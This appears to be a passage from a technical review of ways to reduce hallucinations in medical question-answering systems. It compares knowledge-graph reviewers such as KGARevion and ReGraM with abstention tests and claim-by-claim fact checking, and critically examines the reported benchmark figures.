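| Genes and proteins | 60.3% | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Pathways and metabolism | 26.3% | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Diseases and symptoms | 15.7% | 7.2 | 7.3 |

Lee and colleagues write that higher coverage generally lowers inconsistency, but that other factors matter too. In the published averages, the two are only weakly correlated across the five domains (−0.15). Integrated questions, for example, have the highest coverage but the second-highest inconsistency.

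That exception comes from a single score, the 25.0 for integrated questions in MedQA, which is far above the same domain's scores in the other sets. Without MedQA, inconsistency falls steadily as coverage rises. This is suggestive, but leaving out a set after seeing its results can make a pattern look stronger than it is, and some scores may be based on very few questions.

The domain scores also don't match the paper's main results. ReGraM's overall inconsistency on MedDDx-Basic is 30.5, but its five domain scores on that set range from 4.6 to 14.3. An average can't be higher than all the scores it averages, so Lee and colleagues must have calculated the two sets of figures differently.

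The ReGraM paper also attributes its worst result against KGARevion to poor coverage. On short-answer PubMedQA, ReGraM scored 44.7%, 8.8 points below KGARevion's 53.5%. One PubMedQA question asks whether an ultrasound examination of the rectum is valuable for people who have difficulty passing stools. PrimeKG may include the condition, but the relations in ReGraM's weight table cannot express that a test is valuable for investigating it.

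Lee and colleagues blame both the restriction to a region and cautious verification. The restriction is the more likely cause, because accuracy fell further, to 39.0%, when they removed the reviewer. Poor coverage cannot fully explain the drop either, since ReGraM beat KGARevion by 10.1 points on multiple-choice PubMedQA, where the model may have relied more on memory.

### When the right response is to decline

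Exam questions normally have a correct answer among the options, so they reward a system that always picks one. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2023), in *Med-HALT*, used medical exams from several countries to build tests that penalise this habit:

- **None of the above:** this option replaces the correct answer, and the model has to choose it.
- **False confidence:** the prompt suggests a randomly chosen answer, and the model has to judge whether it is correct.
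- **Fake questions:** the question is nonsensical, and the model has to recognise this.

Lee and colleagues used 300 questions for each test. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Test | KGARevion | ReGraM | ReGraM without the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 22.0 | 19.7 | 21.0 |
| False confidence | 22.0 | 25.2 | 33.7 |
| Fake questions | 22.0 | 24.8 | 2.3 |

When no listed option was correct, all three systems did about as well as random guessing among four or five options. ReGraM got 59 questions right, KGARevion 66, and ReGraM without its reviewer 63, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that ReGraM picks the most plausible option in its region because it has no way to abstain. But the region cannot be the main cause of the low scores, because KGARevion doesn't build one and did almost as badly.

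On false-confidence questions, removing the reviewer raised accuracy by 8.5 points, which is more than chance would usually produce. Perhaps the reviewer accepts triplets that fit the suggested answer, which makes that answer look well supported. Lee and colleagues see a trade-off, since removing the reviewer made hallucination much worse on other tests.

The fake-question results are unreliable because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The main results give ReGraM 24.8% accuracy and 76.5% hallucination, which add up to more than 100%. The comparison with a version without the reviewer lists ReGraM's hallucination rate as 74.81%, exactly its rate on the false-confidence test, so this may be a copying error. The paper also describes ReGraM as slightly worse than KGARevion on fake questions, but ReGraM's published accuracy is higher. Removing the reviewer raised hallucination to 97.67%,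 much worse than either rate reported for the full system.

Two other figures look odd. KGARevion scored exactly 22.0% on three very different tests. ReGraM's unrounded score on false confidence is 25.19%, which is impossible with 300 questions because 75 correct answers give 25.00% and 76 give 25.33%.

The scores also differ greatly from those in the original study, where Pal and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 handled 71.6% of fake questions correctly and Falcon 40B, an open model, 99.9%. This gap suggests that Lee and colleagues used different prompts or scoring, so their results are useful mainly for comparing versions of ReGraM.

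### Looking up evidence only when the model is unsure

A system can also treat abstention as a signal to look for more evidence. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, tested this idea with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The team, which includes researchers from Microsoft Research, used the SNOMED CT catalogue of clinical concepts as its outside source. The system has four steps:

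1. The model writes out its reasoning about a question and all the options, without choosing one.
2. It judges each option separately against that reasoning, as TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN.
3. If any option is UNKNOWN, a program retrieves SNOMED CT definitions and synonyms for it.
4. The model judges all the options for that question again, using its reasoning and the definitions.

Ranjan and colleagues report that the second pass raised the share of questions answered correctly from 82.9% to 92.5%, and the share of options judged correctly from 92.0% to 96.2%. In their abstract, they attribute both gains to GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 together. But the option-level figures are GPT-5.5's results on 1,000 questions from MedReason, a medical question set, so the question-level figures are probably GPT-5.5's too. DeepSeek-R1 improved less on the same set, from 91.1% to 93.4% of options judged correctly.

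The baseline counts UNKNOWN as an error, the same as a wrong verdict, which can make abstention look harmful. When GPT-5.5 judged the options from memory, without writing out its reasoning first, allowing UNKNOWN lowered its accuracy from 88.9% to 87.8%, but its accuracy on the options it did judge was 89.7%.

In the first pass of the full system, GPT-5.5 gave a definite verdict on 97.6% of the 3,996 options and answered UNKNOWN for the other 95. About 225 of the definite verdicts were wrong, more than twice the number of UNKNOWN answers. A wrong verdict does not trigger a lookup, so the system can correct it only if another option for the same question is UNKNOWN.

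The second pass correctly resolved 64 of the 95 UNKNOWN options, but the total number of correct verdicts rose by about 168. More than half of the gain therefore came from options that already had a definite verdict, for which the program had retrieved no definitions.

DeepSeek-R1's results do not fit the described design. The model answered UNKNOWN for only 14 options, which could trigger a recheck of at most 14 questions, or 56 options. Yet about 92 more options were correct afterwards, so the researchers must have rechecked or rescored more questions than their description allows.

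Some of the improvement may also come from letting the model compare options. Ranjan and colleagues write that the model always judges each option in isolation, but their second prompt shows all the options together and states that exactly one is correct, so the model can work by elimination. They note that comparing options usually gives higher accuracy than judging them one at a time.

The team repeated the second pass without SNOMED CT on 100 questions to test whether the definitions mattered. Only one more option out of 400 was correct, and the team concluded that the definitions drove the improvement. But at GPT-5.5's overall rate, 100 questions would include at most about ten with an UNKNOWN option, which is too few to establish this.

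The quality of the definitions made no clear difference either. GPT-5.5 resolved 59 of 89 UNKNOWN options correctly when the retrieved entry was related to the option, and 5 of 6 when the entry was irrelevant or the search failed. Even a related entry could be a poor match. The search returned an entry for a different type of bacterium when an option stated that tuberculosis bacteria are "Gram positive". Definitions also cannot show which treatment a guideline recommends, and some of the remaining errors were on treatment questions.

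The first prompt defines FALSE as "contradicted or not supported" by the model's own reasoning, which limits what abstention can detect. If that reasoning omits a true fact, the model can mark the correct option FALSE, just as it would a refuted one, and nothing triggers a lookup.

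## Benchmark results with and without the reviewer

Neither the KGARevion paper nor the ReGraM paper reports a direct test of whether a reviewer reduces hallucinations. Both papers score whole answers automatically, and only the KGARevion paper compares its system with the same model answering alone. In a direct test, one model would answer the same questions with and without the reviewer. Clinicians who did not know which system wrote each answer would then mark every false or unsupported statement, and every correct statement that the reviewer had removed.

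"Without the reviewer" can also mean two things. If the model still writes triplets and answers from them unchecked, the comparison shows how well the reviewer filters triplets. If the plain model answers the question directly, the comparison shows whether the whole system is worth using.

### What the scores measure

Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions for which the system picks the right option. It does not measure whether the supporting evidence is true, so an answer can count as correct even if the system relied on a false triplet.

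GPT-4o scored each short answer from 0 to 1 for similarity to a reference answer, and Lee and colleagues counted scores of 0.8 or more as correct. If the reference were "Stop metformin when the eGFR falls below 30", the answer "Kidney function matters when taking metformin" would probably count as wrong, although it contains nothing false.

The inconsistency score is a language model's separate rating, from 0 to 100, of how far a short answer departs from the reference. Lower scores are better. The vague metformin answer might get a low score because it doesn't contradict the reference. A system could therefore improve its score by giving vaguer answers, without answering more questions correctly.

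*MedHallu* tests whether models can detect hallucinated answers. Lee and colleagues instead had each system write its own answers to 1,000 of the benchmark's questions. A judge model then checked each answer against a reference text for unsupported, contradictory or fabricated claims. Their results are therefore not comparable with published detection scores.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that automatic judges cannot fully assess clinical appropriateness or safety. They also note that the inconsistency score may change with the judge or the prompt, and recommend using it only to compare systems scored in the same way.

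### KGARevion against the plain model

Su and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B alone, with unreviewed triplets, with reviewed triplets, and with reviewed triplets plus one round of revision. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly over three runs. The averages are calculated from the seven scores.

| Questions | Plain model | Triplets without review | Triplets with review | Review and one revision |
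|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 67.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 73.4 |
| MedQA | 56.3 | 54.6 | 57.3 | 61.8 |
| PubMedQA | 59.6 | 56.0 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| BioASQ | 68.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| MedDDx-Basic | 43.4 | 29.8 | 39.2 | 48.3 |
| MedDDx-Intermediate | 36.8 | 29.9 | 33.7 | 45.7 |
| MedDDx-Expert | 30.6 | 32.7 | 35.2 | 40.9 |
| Average | 51.9 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 58.3 |

Adding unreviewed triplets can lower a model's accuracy. On MedDDx-Basic, accuracy fell from 43.4% to 29.8%, or about 66 fewer correct answers out of 483 questions. It also fell on MedDDx-Intermediate, PubMedQA and MedQA.

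The model proposes triplets for every answer option, which may explain this. On a question with four options, most of the triplets therefore concern wrong answers. A model asked for facts that connect a wrong option to the question may invent a connection. In MedDDx the wrong options closely resemble the right one, which makes an invented connection more convincing.

The results on open-ended questions, which have no answer options, fit this explanation. Unreviewed triplets raised average accuracy on these questions from the plain model's 47.3% to 54.3%. However, the scoring was more lenient, so these results are not directly comparable with the multiple-choice results.

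Su and colleagues found that adding the reviewer raised the multiple-choice average by 3.2 points, but most of that gain made up for the harm from the triplets. The system with the reviewer averaged 0.8 points higher than the plain model, but was still worse on PubMedQA and the two easier MedDDx sets.

The reported average improvement from the reviewer on multiple-choice questions is 9%. This figure matches the average relative gain across the seven sets. On MedDDx-Basic, for example, the rise from 29.8% to 39.2% is a relative gain of 32%.

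Most of the advantage over the plain model appeared only with revision, which raised accuracy above the plain model's on every set. Su and colleagues intended revision both to correct errors and to add triplets that cover more medical concepts. The added triplets may have helped as much as the removal of false facts, and accuracy scores can't separate the two effects.

On open-ended questions, review raised the average from 54.3% to 57.0%, and revision added little. The triplets therefore accounted for most of the improvement over the plain model. MedQA was an exception. On its open-ended questions, the plain model scored 55.1%, compared with 52.6% with unreviewed triplets and 62.6% with reviewed ones, the reviewer's strongest result in the paper.

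### Whether the gains carry over to other questions and models

The MedDDx questions come from a set built on PrimeKG, the graph Su and colleagues trained the reviewer on. This could favour KGARevion. The full system with one revision gained 8.0 points over the plain model on the three MedDDx sets and 5.3 points on the other four, so the shared graph can't explain the whole gain.

Su and colleagues also tested KGARevion on AfriMed-QA, a set of questions from contributors in 16 African countries. AfriMed-QA came out after the models in the comparison, so they are less likely to have seen its questions in training. KGARevion improved accuracy by 5.2% with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 55.5% alone, and by 4.6% with GPT-4-Turbo, which scored 65.0%.

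Across all datasets, the average gain was about 7% with Llama-3.1-8B and only 2% with GPT-4-Turbo, but on AfriMed-QA the two models gained almost equally. A strong model may still benefit when the questions are unfamiliar, though one dataset is weak evidence for this.

The plain model's scores also depend on how the answer options are ordered and labelled. When Su and colleagues changed the order of the options, plain Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy shifted by 16.0% on average. Relabelling the options from A–D to E–H shifted it by 12.9%, compared with 3.9% for KGARevion. Both of the plain model's shifts are larger than the average gain from the whole system. A fairer baseline would average the plain model's accuracy over several orders.

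Su and colleagues attribute KGARevion's stability to the fact that it considers each option separately. If they are right, the stability comes from how the model proposes triplets, not from the reviewer.

### A similar gain without a graph

KGARevion makes the model work through each question in several steps, which might help even without a graph or a trained reviewer. *MedLA* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test of this because its system uses the same Llama-3.1-8B model with no extra training and no outside source.

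Several copies of the model each build an argument from small steps. Each step combines a general medical rule with a fact about the patient to reach a conclusion. The model then rates the credibility of every step as high, medium or low. The copies read one another's arguments and revise the weak steps before the system gives its answer.

| Questions | Plain model | KGARevion, one revision | MedLA |
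|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 67.7 | 73.4 | 70.7 |
| MedQA | 56.3 | 61.8 | 62.6 |
| BioASQ | 68.7 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| MedDDx-Basic | 43.4 | 48.3 | 48.2 |
| MedDDx-Intermediate | 36.8 | 45.7 | 43.0 |
| MedDDx-Expert | 30.6 | 40.9 | 41.7 |
| Average | 50.6 | 57.7 | 57.1 |

KGARevion and MedLA score almost the same on average, even though MedLA checks its statements with the same model that wrote the argument, with no extra training. Much of KGARevion's gain may therefore come from extra reasoning and checking rather than from what its reviewer learned from PrimeKG. Removing MedLA's revision loop lowered its MedQA accuracy from 62.6% to 58.4%.

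The comparison is only approximate. Ma and colleagues took the plain model's scores from the KGARevion paper but left KGARevion out of their accuracy comparison, so KGARevion's scores here come from its own paper. Ma and colleagues' results also vary with the set-up. A simple majority vote among copies of Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.8% on MedQA in one of their tests and 54.8% in another.

### ReGraM against KGARevion

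Lee and colleagues compared ReGraM with KGARevion but not with a plain model. The first three rows of this table are published averages over MedQA, MMLU-Med, PubMedQA, AfriMed-QA and the three MedDDx sets.

| Measure | KGARevion | ReGraM |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 46.2% | 54.2% |
| Short-answer accuracy | 31.5% | 36.0% |
| Inconsistency score (lower is better) | 46.2 | 26.4 |
| MedHallu accuracy | 10.0% | 43.5% |
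| MedHallu similarity to the reference answer, from 0 to 100 | 0.0 | 54.7 |
| MedHallu hallucination rate | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| MedHallu reasoning error rate | 100.0% | 72.0% |

The multiple-choice gain of 8.0 points is slightly overstated. KGARevion's average of 46.2% matches the mean of its scores on the six sets other than AfriMed-QA, while ReGraM's average includes all seven. Over all seven, KGARevion averages 46.7% and the gain is 7.5 points.

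The ReGraM abstract reports a "42.9% reduction in hallucination rate". This figure is the fall in the average inconsistency score from 46.2 to 26.4, not a count of hallucinated answers or statements. On MedHallu, where hallucinated answers were counted, the result changed from 90% to 89%.

The inconsistency score can also improve when accuracy doesn't. On MedDDx-Intermediate, KGARevion and ReGraM both answered 13.9% of short-answer questions correctly, but ReGraM had a better (lower) inconsistency score, 32.0 against 53.8. On PubMedQA, ReGraM was less accurate than KGARevion but still had the better inconsistency score, 24.4 against 36.0.

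On MedDDx-Basic, ReGraM got 11.3% of the short answers right, but its inconsistency score was only 30.5 out of 100. Even if every correct answer scored zero, the wrong ones would average about 34, so the judge rated many wrong answers as mostly consistent with the reference. These answers may have been nearly right, or too vague to contradict it. Either kind would be safer for the woman on metformin than a confident wrong threshold, but she would still not learn when to stop taking the drug.

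The MedHallu results are also hard to interpret. If ReGraM answered 43.5% of the questions accurately and hallucinated in 89% of its answers, then at least 32.5% of its answers were accurate but contained a hallucination. This could happen if the system reached the right conclusion and added an unsupported detail. The gate does not prevent this, because the answering model can still add details from memory.

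### The collapse without ReGraM's reviewer

When Lee and colleagues removed the reviewer, ReGraM's MedHallu accuracy fell from 43.5% to zero. Similarity to the reference answers also fell to zero, and the rates of hallucination and reasoning errors both rose to 100%. They call this a catastrophic failure that shows why verification is important.

Removing a reviewer that filters triplets should not have such a total effect. The reviewer works only in HYBRID mode, so removing it should not change answers from the other two modes. Even if every question used HYBRID mode, a model answering from bad evidence would sometimes be right, and its wrong answers would usually share some content with the reference answer. On short-answer PubMedQA, the same system still answered 39.0% of the questions correctly without its reviewer.

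An average similarity of exactly zero looks more like a fault in the test than an effect of removing the reviewer. The system may have produced empty answers, or answers in a form that the judge couldn't read. KGARevion's results support this suspicion, because its similarity was also exactly zero even with its reviewer working, and a zero is hard to reconcile with its reported accuracy of 10%. A few of the failed answers, or a count of the empty ones, would show what happened. Without them, the fall from 43.5% to zero is poor evidence of what the reviewer contributes.

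### What the short-answer ablation shows

The short-answer tests give a more believable result, although the paper averages the scores incorrectly. Lee and colleagues report an average accuracy of 36.0% with the reviewer and 33.2% without it, and say that both averages cover four sets of questions. The appendix has a table of scores for those four sets, and its last column repeats the earlier results for ReGraM without re-ranking.

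| Questions | Full system | No reviewer | No re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedDDx-Expert | 20.8 | 27.7 | 27.6 |
| MedQA | 51.0 | 24.3 | 25.3 |
| MMLU-Med | 65.5 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| PubMedQA | 44.7 | 39.0 | not tested |
| Average of four | 45.5 | 33.2 | – |

The 36.0% is the full system's average over all seven sets. Its average on the four sets in this test is 45.5%, so removing the reviewer lowered the score by 12.3 points, over four times the published difference. The mistake makes the reviewer look less useful than the detailed scores do.

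However, those scores may not measure the reviewer alone. On the three sets where Lee and colleagues ran both tests, removing the reviewer and removing re-ranking gave accuracies within about one point of each other. There is no obvious reason for the results to match, since re-ranking changes which triplets the region includes only in KG-STRICT mode and the reviewer works only in HYBRID mode. Some other setting may have differed between the full system and both reduced versions.

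The questions may have differed as well. Each of the four scores without the reviewer matches a whole number of correct answers out of 300 (83, 73, 125 and 117). MedDDx-Expert has only 245 questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of 245 gives the published 27.67%. Lee and colleagues may have tested 100 questions three times. If so, chance could easily explain the seven-point improvement on MedDDx-Expert, but not the losses of more than 20 points on MedQA and MMLU-Med.

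On multiple-choice questions the reviewer mattered much less. Removing it raised MedQA accuracy by 2.3 points and slightly lowered the other scores.

This, together with KGARevion's results on open-ended MedQA, suggests that a reviewer helps more when the model has to produce an answer than when it can choose one from a list. That would benefit patients, whose questions don't come with answer choices. But the evidence is one clear result from Su and colleagues and a set of ReGraM scores that may partly reflect some other change.

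### Checking the baselines across papers

ReGraM does not report a score for Llama-3.1-8B answering alone under the same conditions, so the nearest substitute is the plain model's score in the KGARevion paper. This table compares the two papers' multiple-choice results on the six sets for which both publish full scores.

| Questions | Plain model, from Su and colleagues | KGARevion with one revision, from Su and colleagues | KGARevion, from Lee and colleagues | ReGraM, from Lee and colleagues |
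|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.3 | 61.8 | 51.7 | 54.4 |
| MMLU-Med | 67.7 | 73.4 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| PubMedQA | 59.6 | 61.9 | 54.8 | 64.9 |
| MedDDx-Basic | 43.4 | 48.3 | 38.8 | 47.1 |
| MedDDx-Intermediate | 36.8 | 45.7 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| MedDDx-Expert | 30.6 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 45.9 |
| Average | 49.1 | 55.3 | 46.2 | 53.8 |

When Lee and colleagues ran KGARevion, it scored about nine points lower on average than in the original paper. On five of the six sets, it also scored below that paper's results for the plain model, which used no triplets, reviewer or revision. ReGraM beat these lower KGARevion scores on every set, but it beat the original ones only on PubMedQA and MedDDx-Expert. On MedQA, ReGraM scored 54.4%, below the 56.3% that Su and colleagues report for the plain model.

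Any of several differences between the two studies could account for the two-point gap, so it does not prove that ReGraM makes Llama worse at MedQA. Lee and colleagues ran the model with its parameters compressed to four bits each, which can reduce accuracy. They used 1,000 PubMedQA questions, while Su and colleagues used 500. The two groups may also have used different prompts and different ways of reading the model's chosen letter, and reordering the answer options alone can change the plain model's accuracy by several points.

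They also make it impossible to tell how much of ReGraM's advantage over the plain model on MedDDx is real. Lee and colleagues could have found out by running plain Llama under their own settings, which would have taken little work compared with the tests they did run. Their comparison does support the claim that ReGraM outperformed KGARevion as they set it up.

### Tests with newer models

The published results for KGARevion and ReGraM use models from 2024 or earlier, and exam questions leave current models little room to improve. Ranjan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 judged 97.4% of MedQA answer options correctly before receiving any outside definitions. A second pass with definitions for uncertain options raised this by 2.4 points. Their system rechecks answer options and doesn't filter the facts in an answer, so its result shows only how small the possible gain on such a test has become.

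*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) reports a test of a gate with revision on a different task, writing clinical notes from 250 patient encounters. The table shows the share of notes the gate accepted.

| Model | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, a small model trained for the task | 26.8% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.8% | 98.4% |

As in KGARevion, the small model gained more than twice as many points as the large one. The small model was also allowed up to five rounds, while GPT-4.1 was allowed up to three.

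A higher acceptance rate does not show that the notes became more accurate, because the loop keeps revising them until the gate accepts them. The paper recognises this and also compares the notes with human-written references using ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences. The ROUGE-L score fell from 0.536 to 0.502 after revision, which the paper attributes to a checklist that rewards listing more details than the references contain. Neither the acceptance rate nor ROUGE-L shows how many false statements remained.

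*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) tested recent frontier models on 188 complex cases of lung disease. Its verifier compares a proposed diagnosis with a profile of what a doctor should check before accepting it. For pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, the profile includes imaging and other causes of breathlessness. The verifier marks each requirement as satisfied, unresolved or violated, and the system may then make limited changes to the answer.

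The results suggest that many wrong diagnoses began with a missed check earlier in the reasoning. A reviewer that checks triplets one at a time would not catch these errors, since every fact in the answer could be true. But VeriDx tests whether reasoning is complete, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer like KGARevion's would remove false facts from a frontier model's answers.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, which checks written claims, is the study closest to the ideal comparison. It had a clinical expert judge individual claims, including some that the verifier had accepted. A later section covers its results.

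### What two 2026 reviews add

Published reviews appear to offer firmer numbers. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies from January 2019 to April 2025 and listed a range for each strategy under the heading "Reduction in Hallucinations":

| Strategy | Listed reduction |
|---|---|
| Retrieval of documents | 30–50% |
| Knowledge graphs | 25–45% |
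| Self-reflection, in which a model checks its own answer | 20–35% |
| Specialised training | 15–25% |
| Human review | 85–95% |

These ranges use different measures. In the text of the review, 20–35% is the improvement in factual accuracy from self-reflection, while 85–95% is the accuracy that systems reached with human review. A system that improved from 70% to 90% accuracy would have removed two thirds of its errors, not 90% of them.

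Basu and Huynh summarised the studies in words and did not pool their results statistically, because the designs and measures varied too much. Most of the studies reported qualitative assessments instead of standard measurements, and seven of the 44 were systematic reviews. Basu and Huynh rated 11 studies as high quality, 26 as moderate and seven as low. They warned that researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

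ReGraM's 42.9% falls within the range for knowledge graphs, but it measures a change in a judge's average rating. In KGARevion's multiple-choice results, the average share of wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 41.7% with one revision, a relative reduction of 13%. This doesn't contradict the review, because wrong answers and hallucinations are not the same, but it shows how much a system's apparent benefit depends on the measure.

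*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers test medical systems that retrieve evidence. The review found 157 studies published or posted between January 2024 and May 2026. One reviewer recorded each study's methods, and a second checked every entry against the full text. The review counted what the studies reported testing, but did not rate their quality or estimate how well the systems worked.

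Of the 157 studies, 140 (89.2%) tested their systems only offline, away from clinical work. Only 22 (14.0%) checked evidence for individual claims, sentences or citations, the level at which a gate operates. People judged the output in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the judges agreed. Language models acted as judges in 41 studies, and 15 of those described a measure to control the judge's bias.

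Zhao and colleagues found that, of the 27 studies of systems that retrieved evidence from a graph, 11 evaluated the retrieved links or other intermediate results, and six evaluated the quality of the graph. KGARevion and ReGraM are therefore typical of the field in reporting final scores without measuring how often their reviewers accept false triplets or reject true ones.

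## Checking written answers claim by claim against guidelines and literature

A triplet has no place for a dose or an age limit, so other systems let the model answer in ordinary prose and then check the answer's atomic claims against guidelines or research papers.

Researchers split answers into individual claims to measure errors before they did so to correct them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* traces the idea to FActScore, a 2023 method that scores a long text by the share of its atomic claims that a source supports.

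### One answer from draft to correction

Suppose a man of 78 has had a heart attack, and his doctors have put in a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. He asks about prasugrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, and a model drafts this invented answer:

> Prasugrel helps prevent new blood clots after a heart attack treated with a stent. In patients over 75, the usual dose is 10 mg a day.

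The first sentence is correct and the second is wrong. European prescribing information generally advises against prasugrel from the age of 75, and sets the daily dose at 5 mg if a doctor decides to use it anyway. The system handles the draft in five steps:

1. **Write.** The model produces the two sentences, either from memory or with retrieved passages in view.
2. **Split.** A language model turns them into claims that make sense on their own: "Prasugrel helps prevent new blood clots after a heart attack treated with a stent" and "In patients over 75, the usual dose of prasugrel is 10 mg a day".
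3. **Retrieve.** A program searches the prescribing information separately for each claim. For the second claim, it should find the paragraph on older patients.
4. **Judge.** The verifier compares each claim with its passages. It accepts the first and rejects the second.
5. **Rewrite.** A model corrects the second claim using the paragraph on older patients, and puts the new version into the answer: "Patients aged 75 or over should generally not take prasugrel. If a doctor decides that they need it, the usual dose is 5 mg a day."

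The system can then check the new version, as in the revision loop described earlier. The rewriter has an advantage over those in KGARevion and ReGraM because the passage used to find the error also contains the correct dose.

### What splitting can lose

If the splitter drops the words "In patients over 75", the second claim becomes "The usual dose of prasugrel is 10 mg a day", which is true for most adults. The prescribing information gives that dose, so the verifier accepts the claim. The wrong dose for older patients stays in the answer with a genuine source beside it, even though the search and the verifier both worked correctly.

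The same loss can damage a correct answer. Without its condition, "Patients over 75 should generally not take prasugrel" becomes "Patients should generally not take prasugrel". Guidelines contradict this, so the rewriter may reverse the claim, and the answer could then recommend the drug to the patients it is most likely to harm.

Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, call a claim "incomplete" if it omits a condition in the original sentence. They studied 300 answers that a language model had expanded from verified doctors' replies on an internet forum. One sentence said that a doctor might refer the patient to a specialist if certain tests were rare. FActScore's splitting prompt turned this into an unconditional recommendation and added a claim that the tests were rare, which was only a condition in the original.

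Two annotators labelled the claims from three of these answers. FActScore's prompt, which was developed on biographies, produced 75 claims, of which 17 (22.7%) were incomplete and only 14 had no faults. A prompt written for medical answers produced 39 claims, of which 4 (10.3%) were incomplete and 28 had no faults. Three answers are too few for precise rates, but the difference in usable claims is large. Another splitter, VeriScore, produced no incomplete claims but returned no claims for 44 of the 300 answers, so a gate would have nothing to check in those answers.

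Huang and colleagues found that the verifier also tends to accept incomplete claims, because a very general claim matches many documents. Missing evidence leads it to reject some correct claims. With the medical prompt, an average of 93.4% of an answer's claims agreed with the doctor's original reply, but only 63.0% passed a check against medical literature, mainly because the search found no supporting passage. A system that treated every failure as an error would rewrite many statements that a doctor had made.

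Checking whole sentences would keep the conditions, but sentences can be harder to judge than atomic claims. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, using the patients' records as evidence. In summaries written by doctors, 19.8% of the sentences were too vague or incomplete to judge, or were not statements at all, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims. A long sentence can also be partly right, and a single verdict would not show which part needs correction.

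### How the verdict differs from a triplet verdict

The two designs differ in what they can express and in what it means for a verifier to accept something:

| | Triplet checking | Claim checking |
|---|---|---|
| What it can express | One link between two entities, from a fixed list of relations | Any statement, including a dose, an age limit or an exception |
| Evidence | What the reviewer learned from the graph and from its original training | Passages retrieved for that claim |
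| Meaning of acceptance | The triplet resembles facts in the graph | The passages appear to support the claim |
| Possible reasons for rejection | The triplet is false, or the graph lacks similar facts | The passages contradict the claim, or the search found nothing useful |

A reader can open the passage that supports an accepted claim, which isn't possible with a reviewer's score that comes with no supporting text. The passage may still be out of date.

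Deciding whether a passage supports a claim is also hard. *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese dataset of claims from language-model answers, allows five verdicts, including supported, partly supported and refuted. Humans chose the correct verdict 88.9% of the time and GPT-4o 67.5%. GPT-4o did much worse on refuted claims, which are the most important ones for a gate to stop, than on supported claims. Its F1 score on refuted claims was 45.5, against 84.2 for humans. This score is high only if a verifier finds most of the refuted claims and rarely labels other claims as refuted.

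Experts disagree about these claims too. In a study by Chung and colleagues, three clinicians judged each claim and agreed on 88.5% of atomic claims from model-written summaries. Agreement was only 34.0% on claims that at least one clinician had marked "Not Supported". Some of this drop is a selection effect, because one dissenter is enough to put a claim in this group. Even so, a verifier's error rate on rejected claims depends heavily on whose judgement counts as correct.

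### Correcting answers from cancer guidelines

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*, tested the whole sequence in cancer care. Their models answered questions using retrieved passages. The system then split each answer into atomic facts, checked each fact against a collection of medical guidelines, and corrected those that failed. It also linked every fact to the most relevant guideline passages. A later section covers a trial of whether fact-level checking affects clinicians' trust.

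The team tested GPT-4o and six open models. They wrote questions that could be answered from the guidelines and added anonymised cases from tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Because expert rating takes a long time, they limited the study to 120 questions and answers. Several medical experts assessed the results, and a language model graded answers in a separate automated test.

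In the best case, fact-checking improved answers by 40%, and the abstract gives a hallucination detection rate of 50%. If the system has an independent 50% chance of detecting each false fact, an answer with two false facts has a 75% chance of keeping at least one. The reader might trust any remaining false fact more because the system has checked it.

Vladika and colleagues also give a detection rate of 80% in their discussion, but this matches only MedGemma 27B's result in one part of the evaluation. For tumour-board cases, they report balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on true facts and the accuracy on false ones) as both 78% and 91%. Because of these inconsistencies, the study is better evidence that checking helped than of how much it helped.

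Smaller models gained more than larger ones, which is consistent with KGARevion's results. MedGemma 27B with fact-checking outperformed GPT-4o without it, although a language-model judge still preferred GPT-4o's answers for quality. The team think fact-checking is most useful for hospitals that run small models on their own computers to keep patient data on site.

The team's questions probably favour the system because the guidelines contain the answers, which may not be true of patients' questions. The tumour-board cases are more realistic, but the published figures for them conflict.

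Each step relies on a language model, so a mistake in one step can cause a mistake in the next. A badly split fact may fail the check and lead the system to change a sentence that was right. An audit of 606 rejected claims in cardiology, covered in the next section, measured how often corrections do harm.

### Letting the verifier ask for more evidence

A single search may miss the paragraph on older patients. *VeReaFine* (Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues, 2025) allows further searches. A program retrieves ten passages, and an 8-billion-parameter medical model keeps the relevant ones. If these aren't enough to answer the question, the verifier writes a new query describing the missing evidence. For prasugrel, the query might be "prasugrel dose age 75 or over". The process runs for up to three iterations.

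A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, then drafts an answer from the passages that the verifier kept. The verifier labels each claim in the draft as supported or unsupported, and Qwen revises the unsupported ones. The verifier therefore determines both which passages Qwen receives and which claims it must revise. If the verifier discards the one useful passage at the start, it will later reject a correct claim for lack of support.

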